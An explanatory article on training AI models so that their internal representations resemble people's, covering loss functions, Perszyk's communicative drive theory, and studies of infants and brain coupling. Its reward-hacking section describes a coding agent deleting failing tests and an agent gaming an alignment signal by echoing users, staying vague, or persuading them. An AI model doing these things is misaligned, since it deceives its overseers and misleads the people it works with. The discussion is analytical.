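# Training AI systems to represent the world as people do: objectives beyond next-token prediction

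## What does it mean to align a model's representations with ours?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn most of what they know by predicting text. Some cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers think training should also make a model's internal picture of the world resemble people's, so that things people regard as alike are also alike inside the model. This resemblance is usually called representational alignment. Psychologists were comparing systems in this way by 1970, but interest has grown quickly in recent years. ICLR's *Representational Alignment (Re⁴-Align)* workshop (2026), held at one of the main machine-learning conferences, counted 688 submissions on the subject for 2026, against 303 for 2024. That count includes work that only compares systems, so it is weak evidence of how many people want to use the comparison in training.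 But the workshop is moving in that direction, and Re-Align (2026) announced a shift from how to measure alignment to what can be done with it.

### Predicting the next token, and what follows

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, use the opening "So long and thanks for". The model in their example gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Training compares this forecast with the token that really did come next and computes a loss, a number that is large when the forecast was bad:

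$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}} = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token that came next and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. The loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, if the next word was "all", and −ln 0.08, or about 2.53, if it was "that". An algorithm then slightly shifts the network's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

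Predicting the next word well takes a good deal of knowledge. To predict the word after "The square root of 4 is", a model needs some arithmetic. To finish "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by", it helps to know that all three are flowers.

Pretraining, or prediction on raw text, is only the first stage. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, explains that a pretrained model completes text but does not follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions and good responses. This stage, supervised fine-tuning, keeps the next-token loss but changes the data. The *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026), on a system that reads documents, gives a loss for such a stage that sums the same negative log-probabilities over the tokens of the desired answer, with an image of the document and an instruction as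 extra context.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces whole answers and receives a score for each. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank answers, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second network scores highly. For tasks with a checkable result, a program can score the answers, for instance by running the code that the model wrote. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a single reward function that can include both kinds of score, along with penalties for breaking constraints.

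So a current assistant is not a pure next-token predictor, and an argument against pure next-token predictors does not automatically apply to it. More important here, every training stage scores the model's output and not the internal activity that produced it. That activity changes a great deal during training, but as a side effect.

Jurafsky and Martin, in their draft of January 2026, and much of the industry use "alignment" to mean the stage after instruction tuning, which aligns a model's outputs with preferences. Representational alignment instead means aligning a model's representations with ours.

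### Dog, wolf, sofa

A representation is the pattern of internal activity that a brain or neural network uses to encode an input. In a neural network, this pattern is a list of numbers called an embedding. If we treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point, the distance between two points measures how differently the network encodes two inputs.

Take a toy network with two coordinates, the first for how animal-like a thing is and the second for how much it belongs in a house. Dog sits at (0.9, 0.8), wolf at (0.9, 0.1) and sofa at (0, 0.9). Now take a second network that encodes exactly the same facts but stretches the household coordinate by a factor of three. The distances come out like this:

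| Pair | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| dog – wolf | 0.70 | 2.10 |
| dog – sofa | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| wolf – sofa | 1.20 | 2.56 |

People asked to pick the odd one out of dog, wolf and sofa nearly always pick the sofa. The first network gives the same answer, because its closest pair is dog and wolf. In the second network, the closest pair is dog and sofa, so the odd one out is the wolf.

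The second network holds the same information as the first, since dividing by three recovers the first network's representations. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, few of them with a clear label, but two real systems can also hold the same information and differ in which distinctions are large and which are small. Much of the work on representational alignment concerns these differences.

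### Measuring, translating, increasing

The fullest attempt to organize the field is *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler et al., 2025), a survey by more than thirty researchers from cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning. It defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. It describes a typical study in which researchers present a set of items to two systems, record data from each, convert the data into embeddings, and apply a function δ that returns one number for how closely they match.

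Researchers can record a network's activity directly, but they always have to infer what this literature calls "the human representation". They infer it from brain scans, which are indirect and noisy, or from a person's judgments about which things are similar.

People use that machinery in three ways. One is to measure how closely two systems' representations align, without changing either system. In a 2008 study that the survey uses as an example, Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed the same pictures of objects to macaques with electrodes in their brains and to people in a scanner. They found that a region of the visual cortex had largely the same similarity structure in both species.

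Others translate between two spaces, which the survey calls bridging. Brain scans from two people do not line up point by point, because no two brains have the same layout. O'Connell and Chun dealt with this by mapping each person's scans into the space of an image-recognition network, where they could average them across people. Again the aim was comparison, and the mapping did not change the network.

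The remaining aim, increasing alignment, does require a system to change. Machine-learning engineers already do this between models: in knowledge distillation, a small "student" network learns to match a large "teacher", sometimes in its outputs and sometimes in its internal similarities. The proposal is to use people as the teacher. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same survey, distinguishes between freezing a network and training a small add-on that transforms its embeddings, and adjusting the network's own parameters. In the toy example, an add-on that divides the household coordinate by three would be enough. The paper also cautions that a flexible enough transformation can probably map almost any space onto any other, so a match is meaningful only if it holds on items that training did not use.

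Of the three aims, only increasing alignment is a training objective. Its general form is a sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \delta(v, w)$$

The task loss is the model's original training objective, which for a language model in pretraining is the next-token loss above. The alignment loss measures the mismatch between the model's embeddings, $v$, and the human ones, $w$, and is zero when they agree. The function δ has to vary smoothly with the model's parameters so that the training algorithm can work out which small adjustment would reduce it. Some popular scores for comparing brains and models do not vary smoothly in this way.

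The weight λ sets how much the mismatch counts relative to the task loss. Suppose an adjustment would lower the task loss by 0.01 and raise the mismatch by 0.03. If λ is 0.1, the total loss falls by 0.007 and training moves that way. If λ is 0.5, the total rises by 0.005 and training moves the other way. At λ = 0, the human data have no influence. No theory gives the right value, so researchers find it by trying several. One of the first things to look for in any experiment of this kind is how much task performance they give up for how much alignment.

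*The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* shows why anyone would bother with the second term. In the experiments of *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (2024), artificial agents had to develop a code for telling each other about images. Agents could succeed at this while their messages tracked spurious features of the input and not what the images showed. After the researchers added an alignment penalty to the loss, the agents communicated just as successfully, and now they communicated about the images. The task score had not revealed the difference. (Both parties were networks here, so the experiment supports the form of the loss and is silent on human targets.)

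### Same answers, same concepts, same aims

RLHF already brings a model's answers closer to the ones people prefer, but matching answers are limited evidence of matching representations. Muttenthaler and colleagues make the comparison with quicksort and bubblesort, which sort a list by quite different steps and return the same result. It is safer to infer an internal difference when two systems answer differently, though that difference could be in their representations or in the step from representation to answer.

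Two people can both use the word "car" without trouble and still have rather different concepts of a car. *The role of shared labels and experiences in representational alignment* starts from this possibility. The difference shows when someone asks whether a golf cart is a car. There is some evidence of a similar gap in language models. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 models and found that their internal representations often fail to separate opposed moral categories. They report that training on behaviour taught the models the right answers but did not change this structure.

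Sucholutsky and colleagues argue that aligned representations are neither necessary for aligned outputs nor a guarantee of them. They justify the research on more modest grounds. A system's representations constrain what it will learn to output, and what it learns to output changes its representations, so working on one is a plausible way to influence the other. They add that checking outputs cannot establish whether a model will continue to agree with people or only appears to agree under the test conditions. This is a fair point, but it supports inspecting a model's representations at least as much as training those representations to be human-like.

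Representational alignment does not guarantee value alignment, which means agreement between what a system pursues and what people want, or ought to want. Two chess players of equal strength see the same threats and the same weak squares, yet each is trying to beat the other. Likewise, a model could match human similarity judgments about every object in a data set and still pursue any goal, since no term in δ(v, w) represents a goal. Whether shared concepts make shared aims easier to instil is an empirical question, and much of the safety argument depends on the answer.

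### A fixed target or a live partner

So far we have treated $w$ as given, a set of numbers that stands for how people represent things. One version of the proposal does the same, using data collected from people. Hebart and colleagues collected 1.46 million odd-one-out judgments online, covering 1,854 kinds of object, and other researchers have since used such judgments to reshape the embeddings of vision models. Brain recordings can also serve as the target. Once the data are collected, the target doesn't change, so any laboratory can train on it, repeat the experiment and compare results.

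Choosing a fixed target also settles whose representations count as "ours", often without much discussion. The odd-one-out data pool the choices of many participants, so the target is a kind of average over the people who took part, and it has no information about anything they were not asked. Sucholutsky and colleagues list the choice of which humans to align with among the risks of aligning representations.

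The other version has no target in advance. Two parties work out a shared way of representing things by interacting, as people do when they take on a job together. *Alignment is the solution, not the problem*, a talk on what Danielle Perszyk of Amazon's AGI laboratory in San Francisco calls the communicative drive, treats this as the process from which human intelligence develops. Arjen Stolk and co-authors, who study how people coordinate over long exchanges, observe that people settle on what they are talking about even when their signals leave it largely open. They argue that many neural networks are very sensitive to relations among signals but comparatively insensitive to the things those signals refer to.

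In the notation above, the live version replaces δ(v, w) with δ(vₜ, wₜ), where both quantities change during the interaction. The survey assumes static data for most purposes and says only that its framework could be extended to this case. One difficulty is that the system cannot inspect its partner's representation during a conversation, so it has to estimate wₜ from what the partner says, does and gets wrong. Another is that the person can change as well as the model, which is impossible with a fixed data set, and the loss falls just as far if the person's representation moves towards the model's.

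## What is proposed beyond predicting text, and on what grounds?

The main advocate of the live-partner version is Danielle Perszyk, who calls her account Communicative Drive Theory. She leads the human-computer interaction team at Amazon's AGI laboratory, which builds agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer as well as answering questions). She came to this work from child development. According to AI Engineer's conference profile *Danielle Perszyk*, she completed a doctorate on language development and social cognition at Northwestern University in 2018, then ran research at Google that gathered human feedback for AI training.

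### From pointing to science

The theory starts from the idea that infants, who see faces and hear voices but never see a mind, infer minds as the hidden causes of what the people around them do. This soon benefits them, because a child who has a model of a caretaker's mind can direct that person's attention, point at something, and get a word for it. Perszyk described this benefit in *What does alignment look like in a society of AIs?*, an interview with the neuroscientist David Eagleman (2026) that is the fullest account in her own words.

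Perszyk told Eagleman that all animals have drives to survive and reproduce, but that humans also have a drive to align their minds with one another. She distinguishes this drive from modelling other minds, which she calls "just the information part". When two people notice that they don't understand each other, one can adopt the other's view or try to change it, usually by making something such as a new word, a picture or a theory.

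The third step is what the abstract of *Alignment is the solution, not the problem* describes as a selection pressure. Across a varied population, the representations that persist are those that people can compress, interpret and share. For example, you can find your way to a friend's house from a blur of half-remembered sights, but to direct a stranger you need something like "second left after the church", which is shorter and depends on a landmark that anyone can recognise.

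Abstraction and cumulative knowledge are supposed to follow. A word makes a concept easier to recall and combine with others, which matters most for things nobody can point at, such as justice. Writing, mathematics and logic, which Perszyk calls cognitive technologies, extend the process. In *Useful General Intelligence*, a talk to software engineers, Perszyk (2025) made the bolder conjecture that abstraction began with representing minds, which people can't see and whose contents they infer from behaviour. She proposed that a mind was the first placeholder, or variable, that humans had, and that they later used the same device to represent any concept.

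Much of Perszyk's proposal has precedents in earlier work. The psychologist Michael Tomasello's theory of *shared intentionality*, as summarised in *The SocialAI School* (2023), holds that human communication depends on two developmental changes. At about nine months, infants begin to share goals and attention with a partner, and at about three years, children begin to grasp the norms of a group. *A World unto Itself* (2019) also proposed a motivation, typical of our species, to align mental states with other people. Perszyk seems to add the selection pressure on representations and the suggestion that engineers could use it.

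For evidence at the scale of populations she turns to archaeology. Researchers used to date symbolic thought to a sudden change thirty or forty thousand years ago, largely because they were looking in European caves. Finds from Africa now go back about 300,000 years. Perszyk told Eagleman that these traces appear and disappear with population density and contact between groups, and she infers that sophisticated thinking lies latent until people meet. There is a duller explanation for at least part of the pattern. Bigger populations leave more objects behind, and they are less likely to lose a technique when the one person who knows it dies. Contact may well matter a great deal, but finds like these can't separate a drive to align minds from the plain advantage of having more people to copy. (Studies of infants and of people in conversation test the drive more directly.)

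### Building the drive into an agent

Perszyk told Eagleman that her laboratory intends to "build the communicative drive" to see whether agents optimised to understand each other's perspectives would develop abilities that a single model would not. She thinks it would be a bad idea to give agents their own drives to survive, manipulate and gain status, but that agents motivated to align their representations with ours could help us learn.

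In one of the more modest uses Perszyk has in mind, an agent that has worked with two colleagues could point out at the start of an argument that they mean different things by the same word, which they might otherwise take ten minutes to notice. More ambitiously, she expects that if agents discover things people don't know, the drive will make them explain their discoveries, so that human knowledge grows along with the machines'. Her precedent is chess, where human players improved after computers overtook them. But people learned from chess programs by studying their moves, since the programs have no drive to explain anything.

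In the 2025 talk, Perszyk said that engineers should "set the preconditions" for an agent's model of someone's mind to emerge, rather than build the model directly. The preconditions she named are a model of the environment that the person and agent share, and interfaces through which they can interact intuitively. Data from those interactions would improve the agent. She gave little argument for preferring emergence to design, but her discussion of icons suggests one. No engineer could teach an agent every unlabelled icon on every website, so her team lets it explore and learn by reinforcement. The same presumably applies to minds, since no one could write down in advance everything a user might believe, want or misunderstand.

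The icons also show why Perszyk cares about representations as well as results. An agent that learns by exploring may find ways of using a computer that no person would think of. She is happy with that, as long as the agent's *perception* of the screen matches ours. Otherwise a person and an agent could look at the same page and disagree about what is on it.

None of this specifies a loss function. Perszyk has not said publicly whether a machine's "drive", which in a person is a motive, would be a term in a training objective, a reward, or something that training produces indirectly.

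### Would many moving targets prevent reward hacking?

In June, Fortune (2026) reported, citing the *Financial Times*, that Amazon employees had been running AI agents on meaningless tasks to climb KiroRank, a productivity leaderboard that staff had built. Amazon shut the leaderboard down on May 29 and told Fortune that it was a beta version that only some employees had used. Economists would call this an example of Goodhart's law: a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. The corresponding failure in machine learning is reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what the score was meant to reward. For instance, a coding agent rewarded for passing tests might delete the tests that fail.

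Perszyk's case against narrow optimisation is consistent with this worry. She wants developers to stop relying on capability scores and time spent on a platform, and she blames the latter for echo chambers and lost hours of scrolling. She argues that people try to align with many minds instead of optimising for one environment or problem, and "these targets are all moving targets". She says this is why people can keep learning and generalise.

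This argument has some merit. Suppose a trick fools any one person 30% of the time. If five people's weaknesses are independent, the trick fools all five with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. People also learn, so someone who spots the trick will probably stop falling for it, while the trick will keep working on a fixed scoring program. An objective spread over many changing people should therefore be harder to exploit than a single frozen score.

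But the calculation holds only if each person is fooled independently of the others. If all five share the same weakness, the trick still fools the whole group 30% of the time, however many people are added. Flattery and a confident tone are probably much closer to this case. RLHF already draws on many people's judgments, so using more people can't be the whole remedy.

A worse problem is that a partner's representation has to be estimated from outward signs, so alignment is measured by those signs. If the sign is people saying "yes, exactly", an agent can get that response by repeating their own words or by being too vague to contradict. It can also persuade people to adopt its own view, which Perszyk's theory counts as alignment too. In her optimistic scenario the shared model also becomes more accurate, but accuracy is a separate requirement, because two people can agree perfectly about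 something false.

KiroRank is a problem for the argument. If the theory is right, the employees, being human, had the full communicative drive, along with a lifetime's practice at modelling other minds, yet some reportedly gamed the leaderboard. At best, a drive to align would be one motive among several, and whether it prevailed would depend on how much the others were rewarded. When Eagleman asked Perszyk how to better optimise a social network for the communicative drive, she answered, "I think optimization is the problem". That is a good answer, but it also applies to her own proposal as long as the only way to put a drive into a neural network is to optimise for it.

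Optimising for a fixed score doesn't always go badly. In *Why don't machine learning research agents overfit?*, Roth (2026) argues that AI agents doing machine-learning research don't memorise their benchmarks because they learn strategies compressible enough to fit in a few tokens, which leaves no room for memorised answers. On this account, that is why benchmark-driven work keeps producing real progress. Perszyk's concern still applies, because reward hacking is a different failure from overfitting and can use a very short strategy, such as deleting the failing tests. But Roth found compression in agents that were optimising for a benchmark and had no need to make themselves understood, so compressible representations are poor evidence of a communicative drive.

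### Isn't prediction enough?

The obvious objection to these proposals is that a good enough predictor will learn about minds anyway. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues more generally that training on next-token prediction shapes a network without dictating what goes on inside it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but a person doing arithmetic is not thinking about reproduction. Similarly, the brain learns largely by predicting what its senses will report next, and a child learns addition partly because only addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but the child still does real addition. The post's example from AI is a study at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that the model tracks its position in the line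 along helix-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space, which nobody would guess from its training objective.

Next-token prediction also puts pressure on a model to represent beliefs and intentions, because human writing is full of cases where what someone says depends on what they know. In a detective story, a suspect who doesn't know that the police have found the body will talk differently from one who does. To predict the suspect's next line, a model has to keep track of who knows what.

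Perszyk accepts some of this. She opened her 2025 talk by describing brains as prediction machines, which form predictions, take in sensory information and reconcile the errors. Later in the talk she said that language models don't understand language, because they don't understand that words refer to things that minds make up. She offered no test of that claim, and the argument from prediction gives some reason to doubt it. Stolk and co-authors make the point more carefully, describing many networks as comparatively insensitive to what signals refer to.

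What prediction doesn't obviously supply is the motive. Keep $w_t$ for the person's representation and $v_t$ for the system's own, and write $\hat{w}_t$ for the system's estimate of $w_t$. Modelling the person well and being aligned with the person are then different conditions:

$$\text{modelling: } \delta(\hat{w}_t, w_t) \approx 0 \qquad\qquad \text{aligning: } \delta(v_t, w_t) \approx 0$$

Consider a doctor whose patient believes that antibiotics cure flu. The doctor can know exactly what the patient believes, and predict the next question perfectly, without sharing the belief or doing anything about it. The first quantity is zero and the second is large. A doctor with a drive to align would be bothered by the gap and start explaining. (So would a doctor who simply wanted the patient to get well, which is a reason to wonder how much the extra drive adds.)

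*A World unto Itself* treats the motivation to align with others as a kind of prediction. The paper uses active inference, a theory on which organisms act to make their expectations come true. On this account, people have a built-in expectation that their own mental states and other people's will match. They fulfil it by pointing, so that someone else attends to what they have in mind, or by asking what a thing is called. During pretraining, a language model can only adjust itself to the text. It can't ask whoever wrote a web page what a sentence meant, and it can't explain itself to anyone. A chatbot can do both, so the question for current systems is whether ordinary rewards for good answers already teach enough asking and explaining.

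There is a little evidence that training on text prediction leaves something out. In a repeated reference game, two players describe the same pictures to each other over many rounds. Human pairs start with long descriptions and settle on short ones that draw on their shared history. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, which compares pairs of AI agents with human pairs, cites earlier findings that language models able to process images come to use the same labels as their partners but don't become more efficient from one round to the next. This is far from showing that a communicative drive would help. Long descriptions take people effort, but a model is under no pressure to be brief unless training adds it, so a simple penalty on length might be enough.

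There is a good case for modelling people better even without adding a drive. In the talk *Optimized Misalignment*, the AI researcher Anca Dragan argues that a system that infers what people want from what they do needs a model of how people act on their wants. If that model is wrong, the inferred reward may be catastrophically wrong too. Dragan reports a guarantee that a better human model yields a better reward model, assuming that human behaviour is log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that there is a single best region of explanations for the behaviour, with no separate second peak. She says that the assumption probably doesn't hold for people, "but almost". If it is close enough, a developer has reason to improve $\hat{w}_t$ while leaving open whether $v_t$ should resemble it.

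### Must machines take the same road?

Even if Communicative Drive Theory is entirely right about people, a machine may not need the same drive. On Perszyk's account, generations of people trying to understand one another produced words, writing, mathematics and science. A language model trains on the written record of that work, so it may acquire many of the abstractions without repeating the process that produced them, much as a student can learn calculus without having to invent it. The case for giving machines the drive is stronger where no abstraction exists yet and two parties have to create one together.

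Perszyk's stronger claim is that general intelligence can't exist in a single model. She said in 2025 that human general intelligence "doesn't exist in individual humans" and "won't exist in individual models", because it emerges from interaction. If this is a definition, it puts no limit on what one model can do, since a lone mathematician isn't generally intelligent in this sense either and may still prove a theorem. Later results count against it as a forecast, because AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and no developer has attributed this to a communicative drive.

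Her remarks about agents are also out of date, since agents now carry out long pieces of software work. In the 2025 talk she said that models couldn't yet reliably click, type or scroll, and in an interview released in February 2026 she said that an agent might do what you ask one time in ten. Perszyk had already written in *The modern productivity paradox*, an undated post for the laboratory, that developers can train models to click icons and fill in search fields reliably, and that the hard part is breaking down complex goals.

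Amazon AGI Lab's *Designing AI interfaces that align with how people actually work* criticizes some researchers for using "reasoning" to mean only tasks with a right or wrong answer, such as mathematics and code. When people work together, there is often no such answer, and they have to negotiate meanings and trade off values. The same applies to reliability. Booking a flight reliably takes more than clicking the right buttons, because travellers differ about what a good flight is. The distinction is fair, since a system's ability to write a proof is little evidence that it can help two colleagues resolve a misunderstanding. But the theory then depends on the tasks that are hardest to score.

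Perszyk's other reply is that she isn't trying to build the most capable machine. She says she wants AI "that makes us smarter and gives us more agency", and she proposes to judge agents by their effect on people's creativity, strategic thinking and enjoyment of their work. No benchmark result can refute this reply, because a system could prove every open conjecture and still leave its users more passive. I think this is the most persuasive part of her case, but it doesn't depend on Communicative Drive Theory. One could measure whether people think better after a month with an agent, and train for that, without any view about how infants discover minds.

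### What exists so far

Perszyk told Eagleman that the idea is "just a theory at this point" and that she had left academia partly to test it by building it. The abstract for her 2026 workshop talk describes the mechanism but gives no method or data. As of early December 2026, the programme appears to have published no training objective, experiment or result.

The work Perszyk has described publicly is more conventional. Nova Act, the laboratory's agent, pairs a model trained to operate websites with tools that let developers break a job into small steps. She writes that the team is creating thousands of simulated environments in which the agent will learn by reinforcement, and that the company works with customers to find the most valuable uses. Her theory is meant to go beyond this kind of task training, but she presents the training as a foundation for agents that can later infer people's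 goals.

Amazon sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in the theory that models of minds emerge from interaction. If the theory is right, developers can get such models by putting agents in front of many users and collecting the data. Perszyk told the engineers in 2025 that useful products would bring in the interactions that improve the models. Amazon's interest doesn't make her wrong, but it is a reason to want evidence from people with less at stake. In the research that Fortune covered in June, two other Amazon scientists, Gaurav Gupta and Vatshank Chaturvedi, examined why agents tend to outsmart themselves and instead proposed rethinking the software that sits between a model and its tools.

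## What do studies of people show about minds aligning?

According to Communicative Drive Theory, people are motivated to bring their minds into line. Most of the human evidence is about outcomes, such as people's attention, words or brain activity becoming more alike when they interact. These outcomes can occur without anyone wanting them, just as two commuters who catch the same train every day learn much the same timetable without caring what the other knows. To show a drive, a study needs to find someone who keeps trying to align their mind with another person's after getting everything else they wanted.

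### Toddlers who want to be understood

The closest thing to such a study is an experiment by Grosse and colleagues, which Planer (2023) describes in *Cooperative Breeding and the Evolutionary Origins of Shared Intentionality*. An 18-month-old asked for a toy, say a cow, by pointing and whining. The experimenter held out the cow while apologising that the child couldn't have the horse. Children often repeated the request or tried to correct the apparent misunderstanding, even though they were being offered the toy they wanted. They didn't do this when the experimenter understood the request and refused it. If children cared only about getting the toy, we would expect those who were refused it to be the ones who kept asking.

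According to *A World unto Itself*, infants start pointing things out to others at 9 to 12 months in every culture studied. Liszkowski and colleagues found that infants were dissatisfied if an adult ignored their pointing, didn't share their emotion, or didn't look back and forth between the infant and the object. Apes raised by humans sometimes point too, but only to get something they want, and never for another ape.

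These infants seem to want joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing and each knows that the other does. Tomasello treats it as the first form of shared intentionality, the capacity and motivation to share mental states with others. In the version of this account that Planer examines, infants share smiles and laughter from about six weeks, and the change at nine months comes when this pleasure in sharing combines with an understanding, which other great apes also have, that others act on goals.

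This is the best evidence for a drive, though a narrower one than Perszyk describes. The toddlers wanted an adult to know what they meant, but nothing suggests that they wanted their concept of a cow to match the adult's. Correcting a misunderstanding could also be a useful habit, because a misunderstood child often gets the wrong toy.

Planer accepts that the motive exists but disputes how it evolved. Tomasello and González-Cabrera proposed in 2017 that it began with infants. Once mothers relied on others to help raise children, infants who could share attention would have received more care, and the same skills later helped adults forage together. Planer objects that sharing attention requires some grasp of what another person thinks about one's own thoughts, and that there is little evidence of this ability in other apes. Planer also argues that the infants' strategy works only if adults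 already bond with those who share their attention, a tendency that makes most sense in a species that already collaborates extensively.

Planer therefore proposes that adults came to share attention first, because it helped them forage together, and that competition for care later favoured children who developed the ability early. On this version, the drive grew out of joint work, in which partners can predict each other better when they attend to the same things. Both versions are reconstructions of events that left few traces, and the toddler experiments can't show which is right.

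### Learning a word from someone else's gaze

Joint attention also helps children learn words. In *Infants' ability to consult the speaker for clues to word reference*, Baldwin (1993) tested 48 infants between 14 and 19 months old, in three age groups. The experimenter looked at a new toy and named it, sometimes while the infant was looking at the same toy and sometimes while the infant was looking at a different one. In the second case, infants who attach a new word to whatever they are looking at will learn the wrong name. Half of the infants later heard questions such as "Where's the peri?" The others heard "Where's the one you like?", to check that infants weren't just choosing a favourite.

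The youngest group, at 14 to 15 months, formed no stable link between word and toy even in the easy condition. Only infants of 18 to 19 months picked the right toy when the experimenter had been looking elsewhere. So by that age, children can use a speaker's attention to work out what a word refers to. Timing also matters, as shifting events by only one or two seconds made people worse at identifying which word went with a scene (Trueswell et al., 2016). None of this requires a wish to align, since a child who only wants to know what the toy is called has good reason to check where the speaker is looking.

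In Csibra and Gergely's theory of natural pedagogy, adults play a more deliberate role, using signals such as eye contact to mark what they are about to teach. The theory holds that infants are ready from early on to notice these signals and follow the adult's gaze, and laboratory experiments support this claim about infants. But *Contingency and Synchrony*, a review by Wass, Phillips and colleagues (2024), reports that in recordings of ordinary toy play, infants between 5 and 14 months old rarely follow a partner's eyes and rely more on what the partner's hands are doing. One study found no sign that 11-month-olds' brain activity responds when a caregiver starts to make eye contact.

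In the first year, caregivers seem to do much of the adjusting. When an infant's attention wanders, they make their voices livelier, and once it returns, they tone this down and talk about the object. Caregivers' brain activity tracks the infant's attention, but the infant's brain activity doesn't track the caregiver's attention. These findings are compatible with a drive to align in toddlers, but they fit poorly with Perszyk's account, which starts with the infant inferring other minds.

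Perszyk and the psychologist Sandra Waxman study how speech affects the categories that infants form. *Rhythm May Be Key to Linking Language and Cognition in Young Infants* (2022) describes the usual task. An infant sees eight different dinosaurs, one at a time, and then a new dinosaur beside a fish. If the infant looks reliably longer at one of the two, the infant has presumably grouped the dinosaurs together. *Infants' advances in speech perception shape their earliest links* (2019) reports that infants as young as three months form the category when speech accompanies each picture. Tones and reversed speech work less well, and *Birdsong fails to support object categorization in human infants* (2021) found that birdsong does not help infants form the category.

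At first the words themselves hardly matter, and speech helps infants group objects even when a filter makes the words unrecognisable. By 12 months, it matters whether all the objects get the same name or each gets a different one, according to *The precision of 12-month-old infants' link between language and categorization* (2015). This suggests how a community's vocabulary could lead each child to group things as others in the community do. The infant need not be trying to match anyone, because the effect comes from hearing speech.

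### One storyteller and eleven listeners

For *Speaker–listener neural coupling underlies successful communication*, Stephens, Silbert and Hasson (2010) recorded a woman telling an unrehearsed story from her life while she lay in an fMRI scanner, which measures brain activity indirectly through blood oxygen. Eleven people then listened to the recording in the scanner. At each location in the brain, the researchers predicted a listener's activity $L$ from the speaker's activity $S$ at the same location, using nine time shifts between −6 and +6 seconds:

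$$L(t) \approx \sum_{k=-4}^{4} \beta_k\, S(t + 1.5k)$$

A large weight $\beta_k$ means that the listener's activity follows the speaker's if $k$ is negative and precedes it if $k$ is positive.

The prediction worked across many areas involved in hearing, language and social understanding. In most of them, the listener's activity lagged the speaker's by one to three seconds. In some frontal areas the listener's activity came first, perhaps because listeners were predicting what came next. The coupling disappeared when people who knew no Russian heard a story in Russian, and when the researchers compared the woman's activity during one story with that of people listening to another. Listeners with more widespread coupling tended to understand the story better (r = 0.55), but with only eleven listeners the result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (P < 0.07). *Measuring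 speaker–listener neural coupling with functional near infrared spectroscopy* (2017), which used optical imaging, also found coupling that disappeared when the language was foreign.

The two brains may merely have been responding to the same sounds, since the speaker could hear herself. In *On the interpretation of synchronization in EEG hyperscanning studies*, Burgess (2013) paired EEG recordings (electrical activity measured at the scalp) from people tested separately and still found apparent connections, because the conditions had been the same. Stephens and colleagues answer that the speaker's activity usually came before the listeners', whereas brains responding to the same sound would respond at the same time, as the listeners' brains did with one another. In *Content-specific coordination of listeners' to speakers' EEG during communication*, Kuhlen, Allefeld and Haynes (2012) addressed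 the problem by superimposing videos of two speakers, so that listeners saw and heard the same thing whichever speaker they followed. They still found coordination that depended on content.

Synchrony between brains therefore doesn't come only from shared sound, but it may still reflect shared timing rather than shared content. In the simulations of *Measuring information alignment in hyperscanning research with representational analyses* (2024), scrambling what two brains were processing while keeping the timing intact reduced their synchrony only marginally, so activity in two brains can rise and fall together while they encode different things. A better test is whether both brains represent the same items as similar, as in the earlier comparison of dog, wolf and sofa. *A shared linguistic space for transmitting our thoughts from brain to brain* (2023) instead compared brains through the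 words spoken in natural conversations, and found links between a speaker's brain activity before a word and a listener's activity after it.

The 2010 experiment would provide little evidence about a drive to align, even with a perfect measure of coupling, because the listeners heard a recording. The storyteller could not adjust to them or find out whether they had understood.

### Groups that talked until they agreed

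Sievers, Welker and colleagues (2024) studied real conversation in *Consensus-building conversation leads to neural alignment*. They scanned 49 business students while they watched five film clips with ambiguous plots and no sound. Most of the students then met in nine groups of three to six and had up to 15 minutes per clip to agree on what was happening. Nine controls skipped this step. Everyone then returned to the scanner and watched the same clips again, along with new ones from later in the films.

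For each pair of people, the researchers correlated activity in each brain area over the course of a clip, then subtracted the correlation before the discussion from the one after it. The correlation tended to rise within groups, in areas associated with sight, hearing, attention and following a story, but mostly fell among the controls. Since everyone watched the same clips both times, the clips alone can't account for the difference. Group members' brain activity was also more alike while they watched the new clips, which they had never discussed.

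Pairs whose survey answers about the plots moved closer together also showed more neural alignment, but the correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Conversation may not be essential for alignment. Sievers and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers told two groups different interpretations of an ambiguous story, and people given the same interpretation had more similar brain activity. In the Sievers study, the groups were told to reach a consensus, so the results can't show whether they would have looked for one unprompted.

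Participants whom others saw as high in status talked more, gave more orders and more often cast doubt on other people's suggestions. The higher their status, the more influential their groups rated them (r = 0.74). But other people's brain activity moved towards theirs slightly less (r = −0.05), and groups in which some members dominated the talk aligned less. Almost everyone who rated the consensus said they agreed with it. Sievers and colleagues suggest that people may have gone along with high-status members in public without agreeing in private. This is a human counterpart to the gap between matching answers and matching representations, though the neural effect is tiny. Students who were central in their real social network instead asked others to clarify what they meant, and their own brain activity moved towards the group's.

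### From a sentence to "martini"

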